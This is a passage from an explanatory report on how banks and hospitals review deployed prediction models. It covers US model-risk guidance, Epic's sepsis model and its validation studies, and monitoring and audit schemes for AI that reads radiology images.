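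The 2026 text also makes smaller changes that affect how well a bank can compare intended and actual use. It no longer has a passage on overrides. The inventory should still contain enough information to understand a model's risks, but the agencies no longer say it should list the intended products and the actual use. They still warn that using a model beyond its purpose adds risk, and they recommend considering further analysis first. A bank that followed this advice would have tested the car-loan model on vans before relying on it.

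### Whether flexibility weakens review

The argument for flexible review schedules rests on reviewers' limited time. A bank with 300 models might have enough staff for 300 full reviews a year. If it reviews every model annually, a formula that forecasts demand for branch stationery gets as much attention as the main credit model. If it instead reviews its 40 most important models four times a year, it can still review each of the other 260 about every 22 months.

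A bank trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), had asked for something like this in October 2025, when it urged the federal government to promote a "risk-based and innovation-centric approach" to managing model risk. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that a bank can also lose by not using models, and that the new guidance recognises this risk while SR 11-7 did not. For example, a bank may keep using an old lending rule that is less accurate than a model awaiting approval.

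SR 11-7 was already more flexible than this argument suggests. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted each bank to adapt the guidance to its size and risks, and the annual review didn't have to be a full validation. Some of the burden may have come from how examiners applied the guidance. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, a law-firm review of the year's changes, describes past examinations as something of a "check-the-box" exercise.

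The counterargument is that a bank may not reinvest the time it saves. In the example with 300 models, the bank could review its 40 most important models once a year, neglect the rest and cut the validation team. The bank also decides which models are material, and the people who profit from a model have reason to call it unimportant. Internal validators lose some leverage too, because it is now less persuasive to warn a reluctant head of lending that an examiner would criticise the bank for skipping a back-test.

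External checks may be weakening at the same time. The same law-firm review reports that staff cuts have left the agencies with fewer experienced examiners, and that the OCC and FDIC have proposed raising the threshold for formal findings that require a bank's attention. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to reverse policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, though her concern was cyber threats rather than credit models.

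The disagreement is largely about what banks will do with their new freedom. The agencies cite supervisory experience and industry feedback, but their guidance offers no data to settle the question, such as how many errors annual reviews caught or what those reviews cost. The risk of weaker review seems greatest when the economy is doing well. The Federal Reserve and OCC observed in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic at such times, and a skipped review is also least likely to have visible consequences then.

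### The missing near misses

Neither the 2011 nor the 2026 guidance sets out a process for reporting near misses. Lenders need such a process less than hospitals do, because a single default reveals almost nothing about the accuracy of a model that predicts a 2% default rate. To check the model, lenders compare the total number of defaults with the number predicted.

Even so, near-miss reports could have helped the bank in the example. If a loan officer noticed that the model had scored a van loan as though it were for a family car, and refused the application, the bank would record this as an override under the 2011 guidance. A good record would include the reason. A near-miss report sent directly to the person responsible for the model could have alerted them to the problem in the first weeks of van lending, before the bank made most of the 600 loans.

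Banks also keep records of operational-risk events, which are losses and disruptions caused by failures of people, processes or systems. A model reviewer could learn from these records that, for example, a data feed failed for two days and left hundreds of applicants with the wrong income on file. Neither version of the guidance calls for banks to use these records in model reviews, and it is unclear how many do so on their own initiative.

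### Supervising generative AI

Outcomes analysis is hard to apply to generative AI because a chat assistant that explains a fee, for example, produces a paragraph rather than a number the bank can later compare with defaults. The assistant may also word its answer differently the next time a customer asks.

The exclusion matters more as banks use these systems for more important work. According to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC suggested in a spring 2026 report that banks might expand their use of generative and agentic AI for material financial decisions, and acknowledged that methods for validating advanced AI were still evolving.

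The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies issuing SR 26-2 also planned a public request for information on banks' use of AI, which would not create rules. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its technology examinations. That request mentions agentic AI but concerns how examiners assess technology risks rather than how banks validate models.

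Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. In June, unnamed sources told Reuters that supervisors wanted banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks (CNA, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). By October, Reuters reported, supervisors were asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

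On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI, following a recent executive order. The framework covers banks' use of AI generally but concentrates on generative and agentic systems. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

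Examiners are to consider what an AI system has permission to do and whether its use has drifted beyond that, which Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "scope drift". The possible consequences of an error matter more than the system's technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 doesn't count simple rule-based software as a model, so a bank that based its reviews on that definition could overlook the payment agent.

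Validating a system once may also not be enough if its answers vary or its provider keeps updating it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). A bank might test a chat assistant in March and be using a different model by May without knowing it. The framework therefore raises the question of whether providers tell banks about such changes.

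The framework covers incidents more fully than either version of the model guidance. Examiners can look at how a bank would detect an AI failure, suspend the system, preserve the records and compensate customers. *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, a law-firm article in the National Law Review, also advises banks to set up internal reporting of harmful or anomalous outputs. If those reports included wrong answers that staff caught before a customer saw them, the bank would have near-miss data on the systems whose results are hardest to measure.

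## Sepsis alerts whose performance changed in use

Hospitals use prediction models to prevent the event they predict, so they can't simply wait to see whether it happens, as a bank usually can with a loan default. This makes the models much harder to check. One well-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious.

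Epic Systems supplies electronic health records to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It built its sepsis model on data from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

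### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (about 7%).

The model's discrimination, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

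At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) and caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%), missing the other 1,709. Only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Flagging 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model did better than chance. But doctors already knew much of what the alerts showed. Only 183 of the cases it caught were in patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 flagged stays.

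Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes alone. Billing codes are a poor guide to when sepsis began, and a warning is only useful if it comes before doctors recognise the sepsis themselves.

Later research at Michigan raised the same concern about timing. The model's inputs may have included signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). For example, doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics once they suspect an infection. A model that uses those orders as inputs can appear accurate without giving doctors any new information.

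*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model also performed poorly outside Michigan, with no meaningful sensitivity in two county emergency departments. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

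### The alerts during COVID-19

Michigan's data came from before the pandemic, so the model was already weak when COVID-19 arrived. In April 2020, nurses at the hospital reported getting too many sepsis alerts. The hospital switched the alerts off three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against alert counts from 24 hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, counting no more than one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily figures for all the hospitals combined.

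| Week beginning, in days after the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days before | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

The nurses were right about the number of alerts, which rose by 43% between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, while the number of patients fell by 35%.

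It is less clear whether the alerts had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left them with fewer of the healthier patients. If none of those patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts from 9% to about 14%. The remaining rise, to 21%, came from about 410 extra alerts a day. Some of these may have been correct, because the patients who remained were sicker on average.

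*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) calls the alerts "spurious" and explains that COVID-19 changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This would be performance drift caused by a new disease. One of the letter's authors chaired the hospital committee that made the decision, but the letter gives no accuracy figures. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy during the pandemic either.

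The decision was still reasonable because even correct alerts can disrupt care when a ward is short of staff, and many hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections. The hospital also had a committee with the authority to act on the nurses' complaints. Without one, the nurses might have learned to ignore the alerts.

### What a scheduled review would have needed

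Tracking only the number of alerts would have shown no change for the first two weeks, because the fall in patients offset the rise in alerts per patient. The share of patients with an alert was more informative. It averaged 9.0% in the eight weeks before the first case, with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points. On a control chart, a trigger threshold three standard deviations above that average would have been about 10.3%.

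The share reached 10.6% in the week beginning on day 7. A weekly check could therefore have detected this around day 14, one to two weeks before Michigan switched the alerts off. This calculation uses combined figures for 24 hospitals. A single hospital's figures vary more from week to week, so Michigan might have needed longer to get a clear signal.

A monthly meeting would have been too slow unless someone could call an extra one when the share crossed the threshold. Attendees would also have needed to know which patients with alerts had COVID-19 and how many planned operations the hospital had cancelled. Someone would then have had to read a sample of patient records to find out how many alerts were correct.

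None of this would have revealed the model's older problem, which was that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Nurses complain about false alerts because they have to respond to them, but they get no alert when the model misses a case. To find the missed cases, a reviewer needs a list of every patient who developed sepsis, whether or not the model flagged them.

Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases a month. If a model caught a third of them, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so one month of data could distinguish it from a model that caught half. The hospital would have had to wait for the diagnosis codes, but it could probably have made this comparison before the researchers published their results in June 2021.

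Finlayson recommends that hospitals combine monitoring with reports from staff. Clinicians should flag predictions that conflict with their own judgement, and the committee should tell them what it did about each concern. The committee should also hear about changes that could affect a model, such as new laboratory tests, software updates or new payment rules. For example, if a hospital replaces a blood test with a more sensitive one, the model may score the same patient as sicker.

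### The second version

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The new version combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also changed the definition of sepsis used in training to Sepsis-3, a clinical standard that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

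In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, including Michigan, between August 2023 and March 2025. Michigan had resumed live alerts from the first version after the 2020 shutdown, then switched to the second in November 2024.

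To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

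The new version outperformed the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. But each hospital still has to test the model itself. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, perhaps far fewer.

The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available (last row of the table), because Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of cases instead of 60%.

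The figures also depend on what the researchers count. A patient who stays for a week receives hundreds of scores, and an analysis of whole stays counts the model as correct if any of those scores crosses the threshold before sepsis begins. An analysis of individual scores is closer to what a nurse experiences. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 for whole stays but only 0.62 for individual scores. In the analysis of individual scores, there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop at their four sites, but staff would still have faced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours.

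Hospitals can reduce interruptions by silencing repeat alerts for a few hours, but this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. These studies did not measure the alerts' effect on deaths.

In August 2025, Epic said that 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. A hospital that reads about the improved results therefore needs to check which version it has.

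### Why outcomes mislead once clinicians act on alerts

Suppose a model flags 1,000 hospital patients, 300 of whom would deteriorate without the alerts. The model's precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) is therefore 30%. Clinicians respond by treating more patients, which prevents 100 of these deteriorations. The hospital later counts only the other 200 deteriorations and calculates a precision of 20%.

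The model has not changed, and the figure is lower because the model worked. If the hospital had set a trigger threshold of 25%, it would now investigate or even switch off a model that had protected 100 people.

Sensitivity, the share of cases the model catches, also appears to fall. Suppose another 100 of the 9,000 patients the model did not flag deteriorate. The model's true sensitivity is 300 out of 400, or 75%, but the hospital would calculate 200 out of 300, or 67%.

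In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated extra treatment for patients flagged by a published model based on health records. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured performance fell sharply, even though its predictions stayed the same.

Retraining can turn this false decline into a real one. Suppose the hospital alerts staff when a patient's predicted risk is above 25%. It retrains the model on the new records, in which only 20% of the flagged patients deteriorated. The retrained model predicts a 20% risk for such patients, so it no longer flags them. Clinicians then stop giving the extra treatment, and the 100 deteriorations it had been preventing now occur.

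Sepsis alerts can also bias results in the opposite direction. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, researchers identify a suspected infection partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, it may count as correct for a patient who would not otherwise have met the definition. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new version's launch, which is somewhat reassuring. But all four sites had already been using the old version's alerts, so this comparison cannot show how alerts in general affected the rate.

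The two biases could cancel out, so a hospital might see a steady precision figure while both the model and the way doctors use it were changing.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is silent running, in which the hospital calculates the scores but does not show them to clinicians. Finlayson recommends this before a hospital introduces a model in a new setting. The scores can't affect treatment, so the hospital can compare them with what happens to patients under ordinary care. Silent running also delays the alerts, and if the model works, patients miss the benefit in the meantime.

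Testing an alert system silently is much harder once a hospital depends on its alerts. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals could not do without the alerts in patient care. Running only the new version silently would not have solved the problem, because the old version's alerts would still have influenced treatment.

A hospital can instead withhold alerts for some patients chosen at random, or switch them off for set periods. Random selection gives a fairer comparison, because patients in one month may differ from those in another. Michigan's shutdown is an extreme example, and was not a clean test of care without alerts because the pandemic changed the patients and the staffing at the same time.

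Withholding alerts is ethically troubling because it would harm some patients. In the invented example, if the hospital withheld alerts for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, about 30 would deteriorate, including 10 whom the alerts would have protected. In return for this serious harm, the hospital would get only a rough estimate of the model's precision, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

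But the calculation assumes that the alerts help. If nobody knows whether they do, withholding them is easier to justify, because the comparison would also show whether they help. Ansari and colleagues point out that the ethical problem grows as clinicians come to rely on a model and its use becomes standard care.

In a chart review, doctors read the records of a sample of patients and judge whether each had sepsis, so the hospital doesn't have to withhold anything. Wong and colleagues treat it as the standard for judging automated definitions. It can identify patients who had sepsis but never received antibiotics, whom their study could not count. If each record takes 20 minutes, a sample of 100 would take about 33 hours. The reviewers should not see whether the model raised an alert, since that could sway them. They cannot observe how a treated patient would have fared without treatment,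 so chart review is more useful for checking diagnoses than predictions of deterioration.

The last option is to model the treatment. A simple way is to include treatment as an input, but doctors tend to treat the patients who look sickest. The model may therefore associate treatment with higher risk and raise its estimates for treated patients, which widens the gap between predictions and outcomes.

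Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and adding them back:

True precision = measured precision + (deteriorations prevented by the alerts ÷ patients flagged)

In the example, the corrected precision is 20% + (100 ÷ 1,000), or 30%. The hospital cannot count the prevented deteriorations directly, but it could estimate them by comparing treatment before and after the launch. Suppose clinicians used to treat 500 of every 10,000 patients and now treat 900, and treatment lowers the risk of deterioration by 25 percentage points. The 400 extra treatments would then have prevented 100 deteriorations. If treatment lowered the risk by only 15 points, they would have prevented 60, and the corrected precision would be 26%.

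The correction is therefore only as good as the estimate of how well treatment works, and that estimate can be wrong if doctors respond to something that isn't in the records. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. The method is also limited to models that make a single prediction per patient or visit, whereas Epic's sepsis model makes one every 15 minutes.

Hospitals can also count deteriorations among patients the model never flags. This count needs no correction if the model affects treatment only through its alerts, because the model then does not change what happens to those patients. In the invented hospital, a rise from 100 to 150 deteriorations among the 9,000 unflagged patients would be a warning, though it might mean that patients had become sicker rather than that the model had become worse. The hospital should track the count rather than the share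 of unflagged patients who stayed well, because that share would fall only from 98.9% to 98.3%.

### Monitoring at Vanderbilt

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee has built a system called VAMOS to monitor prediction models after launch. Embi (2024), one of its developers, compares the work to monitoring medicines for side effects and calls it "algorithmovigilance".

*Human-centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (Salwei, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team designed the system. They held nine sessions with clinicians, managers and technical experts, built a working version, and then conducted eight interviews to improve it. Users wanted summaries of performance and a separate page for each model. The researchers also identified the practical challenge of supporting teams across the health system as they follow up signs that a model is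 getting worse.

Healthcare Innovation's *VAMOS Collaborative* describes a dashboard that measures models' accuracy, precision, drift, fairness between groups of patients, and how staff respond to alerts. Staff responses provide some evidence about actual use. If a model's precision is steady but staff have stopped responding, the problem is more likely to be in the workflow than in the model. Staff can set performance and safety limits in advance. When a model crosses one, they can investigate, correct or update it, notify the teams that use it, or pause it. One of the models on the dashboard is Cornelius, which predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge.

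Embi co-chairs the medical centre's AI governance committee, but Healthcare Innovation does not name an owner for each model, give the limits, or report any failures that VAMOS has caught. The design study by Salwei and colleagues shows what users wanted from such a system, not whether it makes patients safer. Embi describes the current software as a "1.0 version".

*SMART*, a 2026 template for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of such limits. After a quarterly review, the hospital would revalidate the model if its AUC had fallen below 0.72 or if the frequency of the condition had shifted by more than 10%. Epic's first version, with its AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, would have failed the first test. The second test could raise a false alarm when treatment works. In the invented hospital, the alerts cut deteriorations from 400 to 300, a fall of 25%, so an investigator would first need to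 find out how many more patients clinicians were treating.

Vanderbilt has released VAMOS as open-source software and formed a group of health systems, including Oregon Health & Science University and Mass General Brigham, to develop it. Embi hopes hospitals will be able to warn each other about problems with models they share. For instance, a hospital with many Hispanic patients might be the first to notice that a model works poorly for those patients. His team is also running randomised trials of AI-guided care, including one that aims to prevent blood clots in hospital patients.

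## Scheduled review of image-reading software in radiology

Radiologists can check an AI system more directly than doctors who treat sepsis can. Treatment can prevent the outcome a sepsis model predicted, but it doesn't change what a scan showed. A second radiologist can reread the image months later and judge whether the software was right. Radiologists have little time for this, so departments also need quicker ways to spot problems.

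The software looks for abnormalities such as bleeding on a CT scan of the head or a suspicious shadow on a chest X-ray. It may outline the area, give a probability or move the scan up the queue. A radiologist normally still reads the image and signs the report. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs in this way. This relies on people who are already at the limits of their time and attention (BMJ Future Health, 2026). A radiologist who corrects a wrong result also can't tell whether colleagues corrected the same mistake on ten other scans that week.

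### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that separates oversight of single cases from oversight of patterns. The framework came from a 2025 research seminar and is partly a response to Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

In real-time oversight, someone checks individual outputs and can correct them before they cause harm, as when a radiologist changes an AI-generated report. In systemic oversight, senior staff and developers review results from many cases over days or weeks, then change the software or the workflow around it. In compliance oversight, regulators and compliance officers enforce laws and contracts, for example by requiring the developer to retrain a model.

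One person can work in several layers. A radiologist who overrides a result is doing real-time oversight, and if they also report the error, the systemic team can look for similar errors. Of the three layers, the systemic one is closest to a review routine.

### A systemic review for head CT

Gaube and colleagues include a worked template for software that helps radiologists find bleeding and signs of stroke on head scans. The systemic team collects several kinds of signal:

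- reports of incidents and near misses, and requests for IT support
- alert rates and patterns of false positives and false negatives
- clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode or disagreed with the software
- processing times and the time radiologists take to report
- changes in the setting, such as software updates or new scanning protocols

Clusters give the team somewhere to start looking, for instance if 11 of a month's 14 overrides involve the same scanner.

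Senior clinicians and safety teams interpret the signals, mainly to distinguish random variation from bias or drift. The wider systemic team also includes the leads for each type of scan and the system's designers. The team meets on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and holds an extra review after an incident, a sudden shift in performance or a system update. The paper's template for automated insulin delivery makes the routine review quarterly.

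The team then assesses the risk of repeated or widespread harm. They consider whether the cause is model drift, unsuitable data, a confusing interface, gaps in the training data, or an organisational problem such as heavy workload or poor staff training. They judge severity by how many cases the problem affects, how long it lasts and what it does to patients. A formal body such as a safety review board guides the decision, and the team records the reasons for it.

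The team can have the model recalibrated or retrained, redesign its alerts, restrict its use, change local protocols and training, or suspend it during an investigation. A hospital that buys its software usually can't retrain the model itself, but it can restrict or suspend the software on its own. Gaube and colleagues list dependence on vendors as a constraint, and in one of their examples a clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

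Nobody has tested whether this proposal reduces harm. It applies its template to head CT, insulin delivery, hiring and air traffic control, and reports that filling in the template clarified responsibilities. In the hiring example, this revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. These examples are useful evidence about planning, but a hospital would have to run the review and measure its errors to find out whether it works.

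The template also has no trigger thresholds, so staff have to decide how large a "sudden" shift must be to trigger an investigation. Gaube and colleagues warn that averages can hide clinically important errors, and that staff can get used to a fault until it seems normal. Setting a threshold in advance would help with the second problem, because the team would have to investigate even if they had got used to the fault.

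### Measuring drift when the right answer is scarce

To calculate a false-negative rate, a department needs to know which scans really showed a bleed. A later scan or an operation may settle this for some patients, but most scans have only the original radiologist's report. The department can use three partial substitutes.

Disagreements between the software and the radiologist are the easiest evidence for a review to gather, provided that the department records both opinions. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust studied such disagreements during live use of fracture-detection software, then used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

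*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), a paper about language models in medicine, recommends treating disagreement as a safety signal. It also recommends that clinicians form their own judgement before, or in parallel with, the model, because their agreement with it may otherwise be deference. The paper cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians who received incorrect advice from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI. The size of the effect may differ for imaging software.

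When radiologists defer to the software, a worsening service can look like it is improving. In this invented example, the software makes the same number of errors throughout, but radiologists gradually stop catching them.

| Per 1,000 head scans | At first | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Software wrong, radiologist right | 48 | 20 |
| Software wrong, radiologist agrees with it | 2 | 30 |
| Software right, radiologist wrong | 30 | 30 |
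| Disagreements the department can see | 78 | 50 |
| Wrong final reports | 32 | 60 |

The disagreement rate falls from 7.8% to 5.0%, which a manager could easily take for an improvement in the software, but the number of wrong reports nearly doubles. The cases in the second row, where both are wrong, are called double faults. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends that hospitals track them, which they cannot do from a log of disagreements because it leaves these cases out.

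The next substitute is sampled second readings, which can find double faults. Another radiologist reads a random sample of scans without seeing either earlier opinion. If the sample includes 200 scans on which the software and the first radiologist agreed, the second radiologist should find about 0.4 double faults on average at the start of the example and about 6 a year later. The second radiologist can also be wrong, so a third may have to settle disagreements.

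*Complementary Vulnerabilities* instead recommends reviewing high-risk cases, such as those with rare conditions or unstable answers from the model. Reviewers should find more errors per hour this way, but they can't estimate the overall error rate from these cases, and they miss errors in cases that looked ordinary. A department could divide its reviewing time between risky cases and a small random sample.

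The last substitute, which requires no extra reading, is to watch for shifts in the images or in how often the software reports each finding. If the software normally flags 6% of head scans and the figure rises to 9% in the week a new scanner arrives, the scanner is a likely cause. If it rises during an icy week, more people may have fallen and hit their heads. The team can therefore use a shift to decide where to direct its second readings. This method won't reveal a constant fault, such as a type of bleed the software has always missed.

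### The FAMOS simulation

In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried to automate much of this monitoring at two large UK NHS institutions. Some of them work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform. "Federated" means that each site processes its own images and shares only anonymous summary figures.

The researchers ran stored chest X-rays through two commercial products as though the images were arriving from live patients. They processed 898 images at the first site and 564 at the second, and new results took an average of 20 seconds to reach the dashboard. The platform monitored the images, the products' findings and the agreement between the products and human readers.

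The platform converted each image into numerical features and flagged the images that differed most from the rest. At the first site it flagged 78 of the 898 images, or 8.7%. The researchers report that about 90% of these had a quality problem, most often a badly positioned patient. Flagging them could help staff decide which images to retake. But the number flagged is not evidence of input drift, because the method sets its threshold so that slightly under 10% of images will exceed it.

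**Findings.** For each abnormality, the researchers estimated how often a product should report it in patients of a given age and sex. They then used a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small pieces of evidence that the rate has changed. To look for a doubling of the odds, the usual score for each image is:

- finding reported: ln(2) − ln(1 + p)
- finding not reported: −ln(1 + p)

Here p is the expected probability that the product reports the finding. If p is 10%, each image with a reported finding adds about 0.60 to the total, and each image without one subtracts about 0.10. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, so it normally stays near zero. If the product starts reporting the finding too often, the total climbs until it crosses a limit. The researchers used 5,000 simulated runs to set each limit so that a stable product would cause a false alarm about 5% of the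 time. They made similar charts to detect a halving of the odds.

Most findings were stable. One product reported one type of lung opacity more often than expected and two aortic findings less often. The other reported more masses in the central chest than expected. These four signals could all be false alarms, because the researchers ran many charts without adjusting for the number. If the two products had 40 findings between them, there would be 80 charts, and about four would signal by chance. Neither vendor updated its product during the study, so any real change probably came from the images.

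At each site, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions of 18 over three months. They accepted a product's output only if they agreed with every finding. Agreement at the first site began at about 72% and showed no trend. At the second site it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, as estimated from the fitted model (P = 0.02).

Luis and colleagues suggest that this may be automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from justified trust without the correct answers. Readers at the first site were experienced and had time set aside for the sessions, while those at the second were more junior and fitted them around their clinical duties. No individual reader's results crossed the control limits. With 18 images in a session, the standard error of one reader's agreement rate is about 11 percentage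 points, so the platform would need far more readings to detect a moderate change in one reader quickly.

The study shows that hospitals can install such a platform and run it on their own computers. It can't show how often the platform would catch a fault, because it was a simulation with no known fault to find. The researchers also didn't test any corrective action. They still have to define when a signal should reach a safety team and what that team should do.

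The researchers also lost the second site's raw monitoring data, because the platform kept it for only 30 days and they tried to extract it after that. The results for images and findings therefore come from the first site alone. A department that held monthly reviews under the same setting could have no raw data left for comparing one month with the previous one. Luis and colleagues recommend longer retention and automatic archiving.

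### When no radiologist reads the image

If software reports an image without a radiologist, reviewers can no longer use the radiologist's agreement or overrides as evidence. In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of reporting for the UK, where chest X-rays are the most common imaging test and the shortage of radiologists is about 30%. Software would report the X-rays it classifies as normal, and radiologists would read the rest. UK rules currently prohibit this because a human must sign the report. In Europe, the company Oxipit has a product that reports normal X-rays autonomously and has obtained the CE mark needed to sell it there as a medical device.

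Departments normally use discrepancy audits to compare radiologists' reports with later readings. Nash and colleagues observe that these audits are no longer possible when no radiologist has reported the image. Near-miss reports would largely disappear too, because nobody would be able to catch the error. A missed tumour might be discovered only when the patient returned with worse symptoms and someone looked at the old X-ray. Nash and colleagues consider adverse-event reports insufficient, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

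They suggest that radiologists could instead read a random sample of the images the software called normal. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays, of which 3,000 are abnormal. The software correctly identifies 99% of the abnormal images and 50% of the normal ones, rates within the range Nash and colleagues report for products set up to miss very little. It therefore reports 3,530 images as normal, including 30 that are abnormal.

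If radiologists audit 300 of the 3,530 images, they should find two or three misses. The hospital might set a trigger threshold of six misses. If the software began recognising only 97% of abnormal images, misses would triple to 90, and the radiologists should find seven or eight in their audit. The count would reach the threshold about 76% of the time, compared with about 5% if nothing had changed.

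The audit would take less than a tenth of the reading time that the software saves, but it would protect patients much less than having a radiologist read every image. It would find two or three of the original 30 misses, and the other patients would still receive a false "normal" result. The audit estimates the error rate so that the hospital can decide whether to keep using the software.

Reading errors by radiologists can also distort the count of misses. If they wrongly called 2% of the normal images abnormal, they would add about six false misses, and the count would reach the threshold without any change in the software. A second radiologist should therefore confirm each apparent miss.

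The hospital also has to define "normal" before it starts counting, and Nash and colleagues found no consensus on the definition. One study they cite counted an image as normal only if it showed no abnormality, not even a long-standing change, and put images with findings too minor to matter in a separate category, "unremarkable". Auditors using that definition of "normal" would count an old scar in a healthy 80-year-old as a miss.

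Auditors should see the reason for the X-ray as well as the image. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and an auditor who saw only the image would find nothing wrong with the report.

Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal images will lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees will never acquire it. Random audits could also help with this by mixing some normal images back into their work.

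### What researchers have learned from live use

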